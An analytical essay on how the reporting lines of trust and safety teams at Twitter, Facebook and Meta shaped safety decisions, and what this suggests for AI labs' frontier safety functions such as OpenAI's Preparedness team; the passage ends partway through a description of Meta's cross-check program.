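# What Platform Trust and Safety Reorganizations Teach About AI Lab Safety Reporting Lines

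## Trust and safety teams, frontier safety teams and what a reporting line controls

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied this, telling The Next Web that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to one head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

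The dispute is partly about a reporting line, the chain of managers above a team who set its budget, goals and pay and can overrule it. Social media companies have been reorganizing their safety staff for much longer than AI labs have. They have put these staff beside product managers, beside lobbyists, under lawyers and in scattered business units, and leaked documents, audits and regulators' reports show some of what followed. AI labs now face a similar choice about where to put the people who test their most advanced models.

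### What the two kinds of team do

Trust and safety is the industry's name for the staff who write an online platform's rules on abuse, detect violations and enforce the rules. The abuse includes child exploitation, scams, harassment, election interference and violent extremism. Specialists in these five areas took part in the study *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026). *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) cites an estimate of more than 100,000 trust and safety professionals worldwide, from the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), a membership body founded in 2020.

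Policy and enforcement are the core of most trust and safety teams, according to TSPA's *Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team*. Policy staff decide what users may post and sometimes add stricter rules for one product, such as tighter limits on nudity in advertisements. The operations department does most of the enforcement. It runs day-to-day moderation and manages the outside firms that supply many of the moderators. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* also lists specialists who support this work. Engineers build the moderators' tools and train models to detect violations automatically. Investigators trace networks of abusers rather than reviewing single posts as moderators do. Data scientists estimate how much abuse gets through, often by measuring prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating content.

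Much of this work has a visible financial cost, while its benefit is hard to quantify. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, wrote for Stanford students in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design* (2026) that many executives regard trust and safety as a "cost center" because it disables ads, slows development, blocks accounts and reduces engagement. Stamos also described the profession as in crisis after the cuts of 2024 and 2025. Danielle Citron, who advised technology companies from the inside, and Ari Waldman, who studied them from the outside, describe the same period somewhat differently in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (2026). They conclude that the field is turning into compliance work, with paperwork replacing the earlier collaborations on safety.

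A frontier safety function is the lab staff who test advanced models for severe risks, design safeguards, and advise or decide on release. OpenAI's is the best publicly documented. Its Preparedness Framework is the policy that governs this work. The first version, a beta, made the Preparedness team responsible for researching, evaluating, monitoring and forecasting risks, running safety drills, and reporting regularly to a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company.

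The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties these tests to thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If it reaches "Critical" capability, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A threshold finding is the judgement that a model has reached one of these levels. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced such a finding for Astra, the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

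In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August, and put the compute overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. Safeguards at a lab, like enforcement at a platform, use resources that could otherwise go to the product.

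Trust and safety teams and frontier safety teams do different jobs. A lab that runs a public chatbot also needs ordinary trust and safety staff, and Stamos lists ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney among the places where abuse now happens. The teams differ mainly in what they report. A platform's investigators mostly report harm that is already reaching users and can be counted, while a lab's testers report what a model could do, usually before its public release, when there may be nothing to count yet. In both cases, the people who make a finding usually don't decide what to do about it.

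### Five powers

Suppose an investigator at a social network discovers that a friend-suggestion feature is recommending teenagers' accounts to adult strangers. The company's response depends on who holds five powers: control of the budget and the engineers, authority over launches, the right to decide on exceptions, access to the findings, and the power to remove the head of safety. Each power can belong to a different person, depending on the reporting line.

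Repairing the feature takes engineers, and the safety team may not have any of its own. TSPA's *Teams and Roles* describes investigations teams in which a data scientist or engineer works alongside the investigators but reports to a manager in data science or another department. The head of safety can ask for that person's time but doesn't set their priorities. The head of safety also needs others' approval to hire. Stamos told the Stanford students that Meta had shifted 700 staff to growth work on Reels, its short-video product, while refusing to hire for child protection.

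Launch authority is the power to delay or block the release of a product or model, as distinct from the right to advise on it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, testers and the Safety Advisory Group advise, while executives hold launch authority. The group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and, in the words of OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, makes recommendations on "whether it's safe enough to deploy". Leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

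Safety staff at platforms complain of much the same arrangement. According to 5Rights Foundation's *New 5Rights report exposes how tech companies silence Trust & Safety teams*, many cannot enforce safety measures without executive buy-in. The foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, asks companies in its *Press Release on New 5Rights Report on Advancing Trust & Safety* (2025) to give safety teams the power to challenge unsafe decisions and to have leaders document and justify every decision to override them. A written override would not change who has launch authority, but it would create a record of who made the decision, which an executive may prefer to avoid.

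Someone also has to decide when to make exceptions, such as whether to leave up a head of government's post that breaks a platform's rule on threats. A lab has its own borderline cases, such as a model whose test results fall just short of a threshold. Whoever decides these cases has considerable control over what the rule means in practice, even if another department wrote it.

A lack of access to findings is easy to overlook because it leaves little trace. If the investigator's memo stops with a product manager, the chief executive never has to reject it. A board committee that oversees executives' decisions can have a similar problem, because it needs to know what the testers found but may have to learn that from the executives.

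The power to remove the head of safety affects the other four, since a head who expects to lose the job over an objection may not raise it. The issue also came up in August 2026, when Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) retracted its first account and reported that the only change to the team was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led it.

### One central team or many scattered ones

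TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* says that a company usually first chooses whether to centralize trust and safety or disperse it. In the centralized model, one team under one head is responsible for everything from writing policy to enforcing it, and also advises product teams during design. In the dispersed model, there is no central team, and safety staff work in the business units and report to the heads of those units.

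TSPA sees advantages in both centralized and dispersed teams. A central team can apply the same rules across all of a company's services, and one person can be held responsible when something goes wrong. Its head may also attend high-level meetings as an executive who speaks for users and is independent of the business units. But the other units may come to see the team as a cost and an obstacle, and may stop inviting it to discussions of new products. Dispersed staff are easier to include in those discussions because they already work in the units, and their knowledge can shape a product early, but the company's approach becomes less consistent. TSPA gives the example of a company whose services each design their own form for reporting abuse and have separate reviewers who never talk to each other. Users get confused, and the reviewers' decisions may contradict one another. Dispersed staff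 also work for managers whose own goals may be growth and profit, which gives the staff a reason to go along with those goals.

Whether a company's trust and safety model is centralized or dispersed depends on who the staff report to, not which teams they work alongside. Most large technology companies have centralized, according to TSPA, but a central team still has to divide its work by job, type of abuse or service. A firm with a shop, a cloud business and a reviews site might have a safety group for each, all under one head of trust and safety. Someone who works with the shop's engineers every day is part of a centralized model if they report to the head of trust and safety, and a dispersed one if they report to the head of the shop. The same distinction applies to the OpenAI dispute. Specialists placed in several existing teams are dispersed if they report to the heads of those teams.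 If they all report to the head of safety, as the company stated, the arrangement is closer to a central function that divides its work by type of risk.

Large companies also mix the models. TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams* gives the example of Google, which takes a very different approach to trust and safety in search than in advertising.

### Which executive is at the top

According to TSPA, the head of a centralized team most often reports to the chief executive, the chief operating officer or the chief legal officer. Reporting to the chief executive conventionally signals that safety is a major priority. Reporting to the chief operating officer suggests that the team is closely aligned with business needs, and that safety may give way when it conflicts with revenue. A team under the chief legal officer may concentrate on compliance and have little direct influence on new products.

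Spencer Stuart's *Advice for Building a World-Class Trust and Safety Function* (2024) lists legal, operations and product as the departments that most often house trust and safety. The trust and safety leaders the firm interviewed warned against putting it in product, because that department focuses on growth and can come to see safety as an impediment. TSPA's trio, by contrast, includes neither the head of product nor the head of public policy, whose department handles lobbying and relations with governments.

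All of this is practitioners' judgement rather than measurement. TSPA gives no data and qualifies its claims with "can" and "may". Spencer Stuart concludes that a safety team can sit anywhere in a company as long as its leader has enough authority, but it is an executive search firm that recruits safety leaders and may have a commercial interest in that conclusion. TSPA called the subject "under-discussed" when it announced *Reading Between the Reporting Lines*, a panel open only to its members.

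No public survey appears to count which executives trust and safety heads report to. The closest is *Technology and Trust and Safety*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). For DSIT, the consultancy Deloitte identified 74 suitable companies and interviewed 26 trust and safety leaders. Six of them worked at companies with more than 5,000 trust and safety workers, including contractors, and 14 at companies with fewer than 200. DSIT warns that the sample does not represent the sector.

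Of those leaders, 54% described a single centralized function. The rest had several functions, organized around processes or products, or had dispersed staff with little or no formal governance across teams. None of the functions less than three years old was centralized, so companies may centralize as they mature, though a single round of interviews can't show whether any company did. One platform with a decentralized structure said the structure caused problems with accountability and escalation, and that it wanted to centralize.

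About seven in ten leaders worked in a department called trust and safety. The others worked in legal, compliance, finance, government affairs, information security or operations. These figures do not show which executive each department reported to, so they cannot be used to test TSPA's three-way account. DSIT's only finding about reporting lines was that they "vary extensively", even among companies with centralized functions.

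In the interviews, the leaders who had the final say on safety decisions, at director level or above, all came from small or medium-sized platforms, and even they needed top executives' support in very severe cases. Leaders at large platforms consistently needed approval from senior directors, vice presidents or the top executives. This is thin evidence, since the sample included only six large companies, but it suggests that a safety finding must pass through more levels of management at the companies with the most users. Of the organizations, 65% involved safety staff when a product was still an idea, but being consulted does not give staff authority over the launch. All the interviews included complaints about resources.

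A vice president of trust and safety at a large platform had worked under two chief executives, one engaged with the subject and the other not at all, and said that the chief executive's engagement made a big difference inside the company. A reporting line to the chief executive may therefore not show that safety is a priority, since the person in the job may matter more than the title.

Even with a proper census of reporting lines, it would be hard to separate cause from effect, because few companies choose where to place a safety team from scratch. *Content Moderation Futures* reports that companies often improvise their safety functions, and cites earlier research that such teams are most often "born in a crisis". A company that has its safety team start reporting to the chief executive after a scandal may well change its budget and its rules in the same month, and any improvement that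 follows could come from those changes.

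## Safety teams that advise while product managers decide

The leaders Spencer Stuart interviewed advised keeping trust and safety out of the product department. That may not be enough, because product managers can still decide safety questions if they control the launch and the engineers.

In this arrangement, the manager who builds a feature also decides how much risk is acceptable. Safety staff comment at check-ins during development. If they want a safeguard, they have to persuade an engineering team to build it. If the feature launches without one and people abuse it, the safety staff deal with most of the harm, while the product manager has launched on time and faces few consequences. Twitter came close to this in the years before its sale in 2022, and an outside audit documented the results in unusual detail.

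### The audit of Twitter's Site Integrity team

Site Integrity was one of three units at Twitter responsible for policing misinformation. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's recently hired head of security, recommended an outside investigation on January 7, 2021, the day after the riot at the US Capitol. According to Taibbi (2024), he suggested a consultancy called Alethea Group for the part on disinformation. Alethea interviewed 12 employees and drew on 19 internal documents, retrospectives and training guides. Its 24-page report, the "Current State Assessment", came out in redacted form only because Zatko included it in a whistleblower complaint in July 2022, six months after leaving the company. *Twitter can't afford to be one of the world's most influential websites* (The Washington Post, 2022) and *Whistleblower Documents Show Problems in Twitter's Handling of 'Election Integrity'* (Just Security,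 2022) describe the report.

In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Zatko (2022) placed Site Integrity "in Counsel", which appears to mean the legal department, so the team does not seem to have reported to product managers. Alethea still found that the team had little guarantee that new products would follow its safety advice, and that it depended on other departments for engineers.

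Those engineers had no obligation to help. They put Site Integrity's requests on a waiting list, including requests for small updates to existing tools, and the disinformation experts had to "beg" for their time. Some analysts wrote their own code to get their work done. Edwin Chen, a data scientist who had been in charge of Twitter's spam and health metrics, told The Washington Post that you had to convince another team to do the work for you. He also said the company's technology for detecting hate speech was typically six months out of date.

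The shortage of engineering limited what the team could enforce. Alethea's representative needed five tools to label a single tweet as misinformation. The steps were so complicated that only a very small group of highly trained staff could apply labels, which made it hard for Twitter to label many more tweets when it needed to.

The team was also understaffed. In 2021 it had two full-time employees working on misinformation and four countering foreign influence operations, and many positions were unfilled. Facebook had hundreds of people on this work at the time, according to several people familiar with its operations. For the 2020 US election, Twitter relied on about 100 full-time staff from its site integrity and safety teams, plus volunteers from the rest of the company, in what it called the "Election Squad". Staff described burnout, and senior managers said the company expected them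 to be available at all hours.

Other countries got much less. Just Security recounts that Twitter had named an election in Japan as a priority but could not provide even a reduced version of its American effort. Site Integrity had no Japanese speakers. In Thailand, moderators could only search for trending hashtags, because nobody on staff spoke Thai or had the local knowledge to investigate further.

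Some problems had no obvious owner. When the QAnon conspiracy theory spread on Twitter, executives decided it wasn't a matter for the disinformation team, because no foreign actor had started it. They didn't treat it as child exploitation either, because the child trafficking it alleged was partly invented, or as spam, although its supporters promoted it in a spam-like way. Alethea reported that executives took QAnon more seriously only when events forced them to, such as when the celebrity Chrissy Teigen threatened to leave Twitter over harassment. The warning signs reached several departments, but none of them had to act, so no product manager had to overrule anyone.

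Twitter disputed many details of the audit. A senior official, speaking anonymously, told The Washington Post that a report based on 12 interviews tended to exaggerate individual worries. The official said the staffing figures covered only the senior policy experts who set the rules, while 2,200 people, most of them contractors, enforced them. The company also argued that Alethea had looked at a single team at a time when Twitter had far fewer staff. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of safety and integrity, said that companies can't moderate at scale by adding staff alone and need people and technology working together.

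The objection about staffing is fair, since the comparison with Facebook's hundreds is useful only if both numbers cover the same jobs. But it doesn't answer the finding about engineers, which Roth's point about technology makes more important. If tools are supposed to do much of the moderation, a safety team that has to beg for them is in a weak position however many moderators the company hires.

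It is harder to say how much of this came from the structure and how much from a lack of money. Twitter had $1.2 billion in revenue in the same quarter that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had $28 billion, and it had 7,000 employees to Meta's 83,000. With a larger budget, Site Integrity might have hired its own engineers and relied less on others' cooperation, but it still would have had no power to hold back a launch.

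### Fleets and Birdwatch

Two launches illustrate what that meant in practice. The first was Fleets, a feature for posts that disappeared after 24 hours. The Business Standard's *Twitter slows rollout of disappearing 'fleets' worldwide* (2020) reported that Twitter had tested it in Brazil, Italy, India and South Korea. The US presidential election of November 3, 2020 complicated the feature's worldwide release.

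Twitter delayed Fleets until after the election. According to Just Security, the company was so busy with election misinformation that it did not have enough staff to support the launch properly. So safety concerns could delay a product even though the safety team had no formal veto. But the circumstances were unusually favorable, because the election had a fixed date, everyone in the company knew about it, and the people needed for the launch were visibly busy with other work. A warning about a less famous event, or about a risk with no date, would have been less persuasive.

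The worldwide launch began on November 17, and problems appeared almost immediately. Vice reported that several users could see Fleets from people who had blocked them. Users posting Fleets could also tag people who had blocked them, and critics pointed out that the feature allowed unwanted direct messages. The extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino posted a series of Fleets containing misinformation and links that Twitter had banned. Twitter flagged only one, which connected the coronavirus with cell phone towers, according to Techdirt (2021).

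Twitter slowed the rollout the day after launch, citing performance and stability. Its product lead, Kayvon Beykpour, was the one who told the public how and when Twitter would address the harassment problems. He said it would remove the links from unwanted tags within a day, but that "better solutions" to the other problems would take longer, Reuters (2020) reported. This does not prove that a product manager overruled a safety warning, and the blocking failures look like ordinary bugs. But Twitter had already tested Fleets in four countries, and checking whether a new feature respects blocks is a basic part of preparing for abuse. Delaying the launch protected the election period, but Fleets still was not ready when it launched.

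Birdwatch invited selected Twitter users to attach public notes to tweets they considered misleading. In the weeks before its launch in early 2021, Twitter's own experts warned managers that conspiracy theorists could easily exploit it, and a written record of that warning exists. The managers did not heed the experts. The night before the launch, engineers and managers learned that they had accepted a QAnon supporter, who would have been able to annotate news-related tweets.

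The senior Twitter official who criticized the audit said that it exaggerated the worries about Birdwatch in particular. Events in the program's first weeks partly support those worries. On February 5, Twitter put a warning on a tweet by the YouTuber Tim Pool, who had written that the 2020 election was rigged, and turned off engagement because of "a risk of violence". Poynter reported, from an analysis of Twitter data, that Birdwatch users overwhelmingly said the same tweet was not misleading and that most of them rated the notes defending it as helpful.

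That is one tweet in an experiment, and experiments are supposed to turn up problems. Twitter later expanded Birdwatch and renamed it Community Notes. A safety team with authority over launches might have delayed the program until it had better screening, which would probably have been an improvement, or might have canceled it. In January 2021, the safety experts had no way to require a specific fix, such as a check on applicants, before the launch.

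### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta had far more money than Twitter and, for several years, a stronger check on its product teams, because its risk reviewers had launch authority. Before Meta changed a product, they asked whether the change could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. Updates could not go out to billions of users until the reviewers approved them, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025).

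They owed some of that authority to a regulator. Meta has had to review products for privacy since a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* explains that in 2019 the company paid $5 billion for violating that agreement and accepted stricter controls, with independent audits every other year until 2039. The settlement also led Meta to move an executive, Michel Protti, into a new role in charge of product privacy.

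In February 2025 Meta began taking authority back from its privacy teams. Product teams would have the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product, according to an internal post described in *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* (Huang, 2025). Executives said privacy reviews had slowed launches.

That May, Allyn and Bond reported, citing internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the areas of risk and the requirements for addressing them. The product team then verifies that it has met those requirements and launches. People still review some projects, including ones that involve new risks, but human review is no longer the default, and product teams decide when to request it.

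Much therefore depends on how well the product team understands its own risks. If it overlooks a way to misuse a feature, its answers to the questionnaire will probably omit it too, and the AI system will have less information to work with. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta does not primarily evaluate them on privacy or give them incentives to put it first. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

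Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing those decisions, and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". The internal documents suggest a wider plan, since Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. However, the documents date from early in the rollout, and Meta may not have automated those reviews.

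The audits are the most important part of Meta's answer, but an audit after launch is a weaker check than approval before it, because by the time an auditor finds that a feature exposes teenagers to strangers, some teenagers have already been exposed. Audits can still reduce later harm if Meta uses them to correct the system, so it matters how many decisions the auditors examine, how soon they examine them, and how often they disagree with the AI.

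In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization. Meta didn't say how many, but The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), summarizing a New York Times report, put the number at more than 100. Most of these employees had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. People would continue to review "high or novel risk" products, while AI would review low-risk updates, with human audits afterwards. Meta also merged three compliance teams into one office managed from London, as far as Radical Compliance could tell from published accounts of the memo announcing the cuts.

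Protti explained in that memo that Meta had replaced "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent and automated process. Protti wrote that this had made compliance more accurate and reliable, and that some areas no longer needed as many roles. The Week mentions executives' frustration with a risk team that slowed product development as another likely reason. Radical Compliance found Protti's account plausible because Meta had grown so erratically in the early 2020s that it could easily have had inefficient processes to improve. It also said that chief executives in general might be using AI as cover for layoffs they already wanted. These explanations are compatible, since a company can improve its software and also want fewer people in a position to object.

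### What is known about the results

In March 2026 Meta published its own account, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. In it, Protti (2026) wrote that the company had turned its privacy review into a broader risk review with "AI at its core". In most cases AI now makes a first pass and experts check its accuracy, with manual processes as the fallback. Protti claimed "dramatically better outcomes" but gave no figures for incidents, missed risks or decisions that experts reversed.

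Those missing figures matter because the program is large. According to Meta's *Privacy progress update*, the company reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If it has automated 90% of these reviews, the system handles about 1,600 a month. An error rate of 1% would mean about 16 flawed decisions a month, some trivial and others possibly serious. Human reviewers also make mistakes, so a fair test would compare the two error rates on similar projects.

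An independent committee of Meta's board receives briefings on the privacy program at least quarterly. It can't look at thousands of individual reviews, but it could ask for this comparison. The FTC's required audits are another way to get it, at least for privacy.

Comparing Europe with the United States might provide another kind of test. According to an internal announcement, Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep decisions and oversight for products and user data in the European Union, which could partly insulate European users from the move to automated reviews. If the same feature went through a fuller review in the EU than in the United States, investigators could compare the problems each review found. Comparing the resulting harm would be harder because EU law already requires Meta to police its platforms more strictly. Meta also introduced the automated reviews not long after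 ending its fact-checking program and loosening its rules on hate speech, so an increase in harmful content in 2025 could have come from any of these changes.

A later Reuters report, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (August 2026), gives a reason to be cautious about Meta's general claims for automation. It describes a plan to have AI take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Meta laid off 10% of its staff in May but called off preparations for a second round planned for November. By the time it did, its internal data suggested that AI agents were not delivering the productivity gains it had hoped for. The agents were a different and more ambitious use of AI than filling in review forms, so their disappointing results are weak evidence about whether the risk reviews work.

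### The case for leaving the decision with product

Product managers have a good argument for owning safety decisions, and the simplest part of it is speed. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automated systems could cut duplicated effort and that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, with checks by people. Krieger also saw room to streamline the reviews. Speed can help users directly when a company is launching a safeguard, and whoever controls the engineers can repair a faulty feature soonest.

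Twitter's record offers some support for letting product managers decide. It was the first company to ask people whether they had read an article before sharing it, and the first to ban deepfakes. Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, thought other companies should copy some of Twitter's efforts, and attributed its willingness to experiment to its thin staffing and smaller revenue. That is evidence in favor of small, fast-moving companies, but not necessarily of letting product managers decide. A policy team can write a rule banning deepfakes, while the prompt about unread articles needed product engineers.

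The people who build a system also know it best, and they can add protections that are difficult to add later. Meta's strongest example is end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone outside a chat, including Meta, from reading the messages. Engineers spent years rebuilding much of Messenger's underlying software to make encryption the default for personal chats, which a reviewer commenting at a check-in could not have done. But encryption also prevents Meta's investigators from reading messages that contain abuse, so a product team that owns the decision is choosing between two kinds of safety as well as between safety and growth.

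Meta says that it now builds privacy in from the start. It places privacy teams inside its product groups, and twice a year product teams spend an average of six to eight weeks planning privacy work. Its AI tools scan proposals and code for problems before a product reaches testing. Meta also says that privacy is a core part of performance evaluations for engineering teams, which would partly address Krieger's complaint about incentives. Allyn and Bond list launching quickly among the measures that Meta uses to judge product teams, so the effect depends on how much privacy counts against speed. These claims are Meta's description of its own program, and they concern privacy much more than the risks to children or the spread of violent content that the old reviews also covered.

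The argument is most convincing for rules that engineers can write into software, such as a requirement to delete a user's data within a certain time. Meta can build a single tool that does the deletion, have every product use it, and check continuously that it works, which is probably more reliable than asking a reviewer to remember the rule 1,800 times a month. Twitter's experts, however, saw the danger in Birdwatch by imagining what a hostile group would do with a new product, and a list of existing requirements would be unlikely to include that danger. To address this, Meta sends new kinds of products, such as certain AI features, to senior experts and turns their decisions into requirements for later projects. But someone first has to notice that a product raises a new kind of risk, and under the process in the 2025 documents that is usually the team that wants to launch it.

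## Safety decisions that pass through the lobbying department

Product managers want to launch on time, while lobbyists want to keep the company on good terms with the governments that regulate it. Facebook regularly asked its lobbyists, the public policy team, whether to enforce its rules against politicians and political media, so a politician who disliked a decision could complain to lobbyists who had a say in it.

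### One vice president for rules and governments

Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, joined Facebook in 2011 to lead its Washington outreach and became vice president of global public policy in 2014. By 2020 he was also in charge of content policy, the team that set and enforced the platform's rules. BuzzFeed News described this arrangement in a February 2021 article based on internal documents and interviews with 14 current and former employees. Slashdot's *Did Facebook Change Its Rules to Placate the Right?* quotes the article at length. Kaplan reported to Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister whom Facebook had hired in 2018 to run global affairs.

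Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, had publicly criticized this structure in May 2020. He wrote that one organization was "responsible for both the rules of the platform and keeping governments happy", and that it is hard to apply abstract principles when your performance depends on keeping politicians from investigating the company. He added that Facebook generally hired its local policy heads outside the United States from the ruling party. Stamos wanted separate vice presidents for platform rules and government relations, so that the two would have to argue their cases openly.

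Some employees also wanted Facebook to stop having both teams report to Kaplan. At least six resigned after the November 2020 election with farewell posts criticizing the company's leaders for ignoring their own experts, according to BuzzFeed News. Four of them named the policy organization as an obstacle to their work and asked for this change in reporting lines.

### The December 2020 memo

The most detailed of these complaints is *Political Influences on Content Policy*, which a departing data scientist posted internally in December 2020. The data scientist praised the content policy staff and called Facebook's moderation system "a massive achievement", but complained that Facebook routinely consulted public policy and communications staff on enforcement, new rules and algorithms, and that they often blocked changes that could hurt powerful political actors.

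The main evidence on enforcement concerned misinformation. Facebook paid outside fact-checkers to rate posts and penalized publishers it designated as repeat offenders. In early 2020, public policy staff filed several requests to reconsider such designations. Most of the requests were for large conservative publishers, including Breitbart, Charlie Kirk, Diamond and Silk, and PragerU, and many of the designations were overturned. In one request, staff warned that the publisher was "extremely sensitive" and had not hesitated to complain publicly about alleged bias against conservatives.

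The pattern may have an innocent explanation. If fact-checkers penalized conservative publishers more often, those publishers would file more complaints, some of them justified. The memo has no count of total designations or failed requests, so it can't show how much more likely a conservative publisher was to escape a penalty. The remark about a "sensitive" partner is better evidence, because a publisher's willingness to complain in public doesn't affect whether its posts are false.

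A 2019 dispute shows how an exception could come about. Live Action, an anti-abortion group, posted a video claiming that abortion is never medically necessary. The fact-checker Health Feedback rated the claim false, and Facebook labeled the video. After Republican senators complained, Facebook filed its own complaint with the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for fact-checkers, because the people who had checked the video were affiliated with advocacy groups. Facebook also reclassified the video as ineligible for fact-checking, under a draft policy that, as far as the data scientist could tell, it never formally released. The network upheld the rating but found that the fact-checkers should have disclosed their affiliations. The senators' side had a legitimate grievance about disclosure, but Facebook responded by exempting the video from a rule that still applied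 to everyone else.

The claim about algorithms matters more for ordinary users, since a change in ranking affects far more posts than a single exemption. Public policy staff took part in reviewing major changes to the News Feed and recommendations, and they commonly focused on the effects on politicians and large news sources. In July 2020 a reviewer vetoed changes to how Facebook recommended groups, writing that some producers would lose distribution, which could lead to accusations of "shadow-banning" or bias during the election campaign. The data scientist quoted another employee who had seen working safeguards rolled back over similar fears.

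The data scientist also objected that senior executives, sometimes Mark Zuckerberg, made the final call on whether prominent posts, including posts by President Trump, broke the rules. The data scientist argued that if these decisions really applied a written policy, the specialists in that policy should be making them.

According to the memo, Facebook usually explained that public policy staff contributed translation, knowledge of local politics and an understanding of regulatory risks. The data scientist replied that an independent team could supply the first two, and that Facebook could obey a country's laws without having the people who negotiate with its government judge its politicians' posts. Under the proposed "firewall", public policy staff would still manage relationships and explain decisions to politicians, but would not help make those decisions. Facebook already separated enforcement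 this way for advertising, according to the memo.

Colleagues disagreed in the comments. One objected that Facebook was already removing too much speech and that outside fact-checkers have political motives too. Another thought the data scientist was probably right on every point but feared that following the advice could "hasten our own demise", presumably by provoking governments. A third pointed out that Twitter's content policy and public policy teams reported through different chains, so the separation was possible and Facebook had "simply chosen not to do it that way".

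Twitter's example also shows that separating safety from lobbying guarantees little. Its safety staff avoided that conflict of interest but still struggled to get engineers.

### Alex Jones and T. Raja Singh

In April 2019 Facebook was preparing to ban Alex Jones, the founder of the conspiracy site Infowars. Its existing rule also prohibited other users from posting praise and support for banned figures. According to BuzzFeed News, Zuckerberg overruled the company's experts and limited the ban to Jones and Infowars, so supporters could still post praise for him. "Mark personally didn't like the punishment, so he changed the rules," a former policy employee said. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg personally intervened to soften Alex Jones' Facebook ban* (2021) summarizes the same claim.

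Wagner (2019) reported in *Facebook Bans High-Profile Figures Alex Jones, Yiannopoulos and Farrakhan* that Facebook announced the ban on Jones on May 2, along with bans on several others, including Milo Yiannopoulos and Louis Farrakhan. Facebook said it would also remove any content that included Infowars articles, videos or radio clips. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook has banned a list of “dangerous” extremist celebrities* (2019) quotes the company's public explanation that it had always banned people who promote violence and hate "regardless of ideology". This explained Jones's ban but did not explain why Facebook still allowed his supporters to praise him.

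Two former employees told BuzzFeed News that working out the new category delayed Facebook's removal of militant groups such as the Oath Keepers, some of whose members later took part in the attack on the US Capitol. The claim of a delay depends on anonymous sources and on a guess about how quickly Facebook would otherwise have acted.

Zuckerberg, the chief executive, changed the rule in the Jones case, although the case is often cited as an example of Kaplan's influence. A firewall between content policy and public policy would not have prevented the change. There is also a reasonable argument for Zuckerberg's position, since banning a person restricts speech less than banning everyone else from defending that person. The main objection is to the procedure, because he made a new rule for one famous case after several teams had spent a long time developing the old one.

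In India, the public policy team's role is much clearer. T. Raja Singh, a state legislator from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), had called for violence against Muslims and threatened to raze mosques. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Dawn's *Facebook refused to check hate speech by India's BJP fearing business fallout* (2020), Facebook staff concluded in 2020 that he had broken the hate-speech rules. The employees who police the platform wanted a permanent ban. But Ankhi Das, Facebook's top public policy executive in India, opposed applying the rules to Singh, and he kept his account. The Quint's *Facebook Let BJP Leaders Get Away With Posting Hate Speech* also reports this.

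The Journal published its report on August 14, 2020. According to Fortune (2020), Facebook deleted posts by Singh and three other Hindu nationalists only after the newspaper asked about them. The head of an Indian parliamentary committee said he would seek an explanation. Facebook banned Singh in early September.

A Facebook spokesman acknowledged that Das had raised concerns about the political fallout from designating Singh a dangerous individual, but said her opposition "wasn't the sole factor". Global Voices' *Facebook denies accusations of fuelling hate speech and pro-BJP bias in India* (2020) reported that on September 16 the head of Facebook India denied that the company profited from hate speech. Neither statement identified the other factors. Internal discussions quoted in the memo suggest one possibility, that the designation was still under review after six months.

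Six months was a long time because Facebook had listed India among five countries at "severe risk" or worse of societal violence, according to leaked company documents that Harvard's Shorenstein Center later examined. Das may have known Indian politics better than anyone at headquarters, so Facebook had good reason to ask for her advice. But her knowledge didn't justify letting her block a penalty against a ruling-party legislator when she depended on the party's goodwill.

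### Extra review for prominent accounts

Facebook handled Singh's case as an exception, but it also had a standing program, called cross-check, that delayed enforcement against prominent users. Frances Haugen leaked documents about the program to The Wall Street Journal in 2021, and Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, then asked its Oversight Board to examine it. The board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, gives the fullest public description.

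When an ordinary user's post appears to break a rule, Meta usually removes it. When the user is on a cross-check list, the post stays up while more people look at it:

1. An automated system or a human reviewer flags the post.
2. A regional team with knowledge of the language and the market reviews it.
3. A more specialized group, the Early Response Team, reviews it and may apply exceptions, such as one for newsworthy posts.
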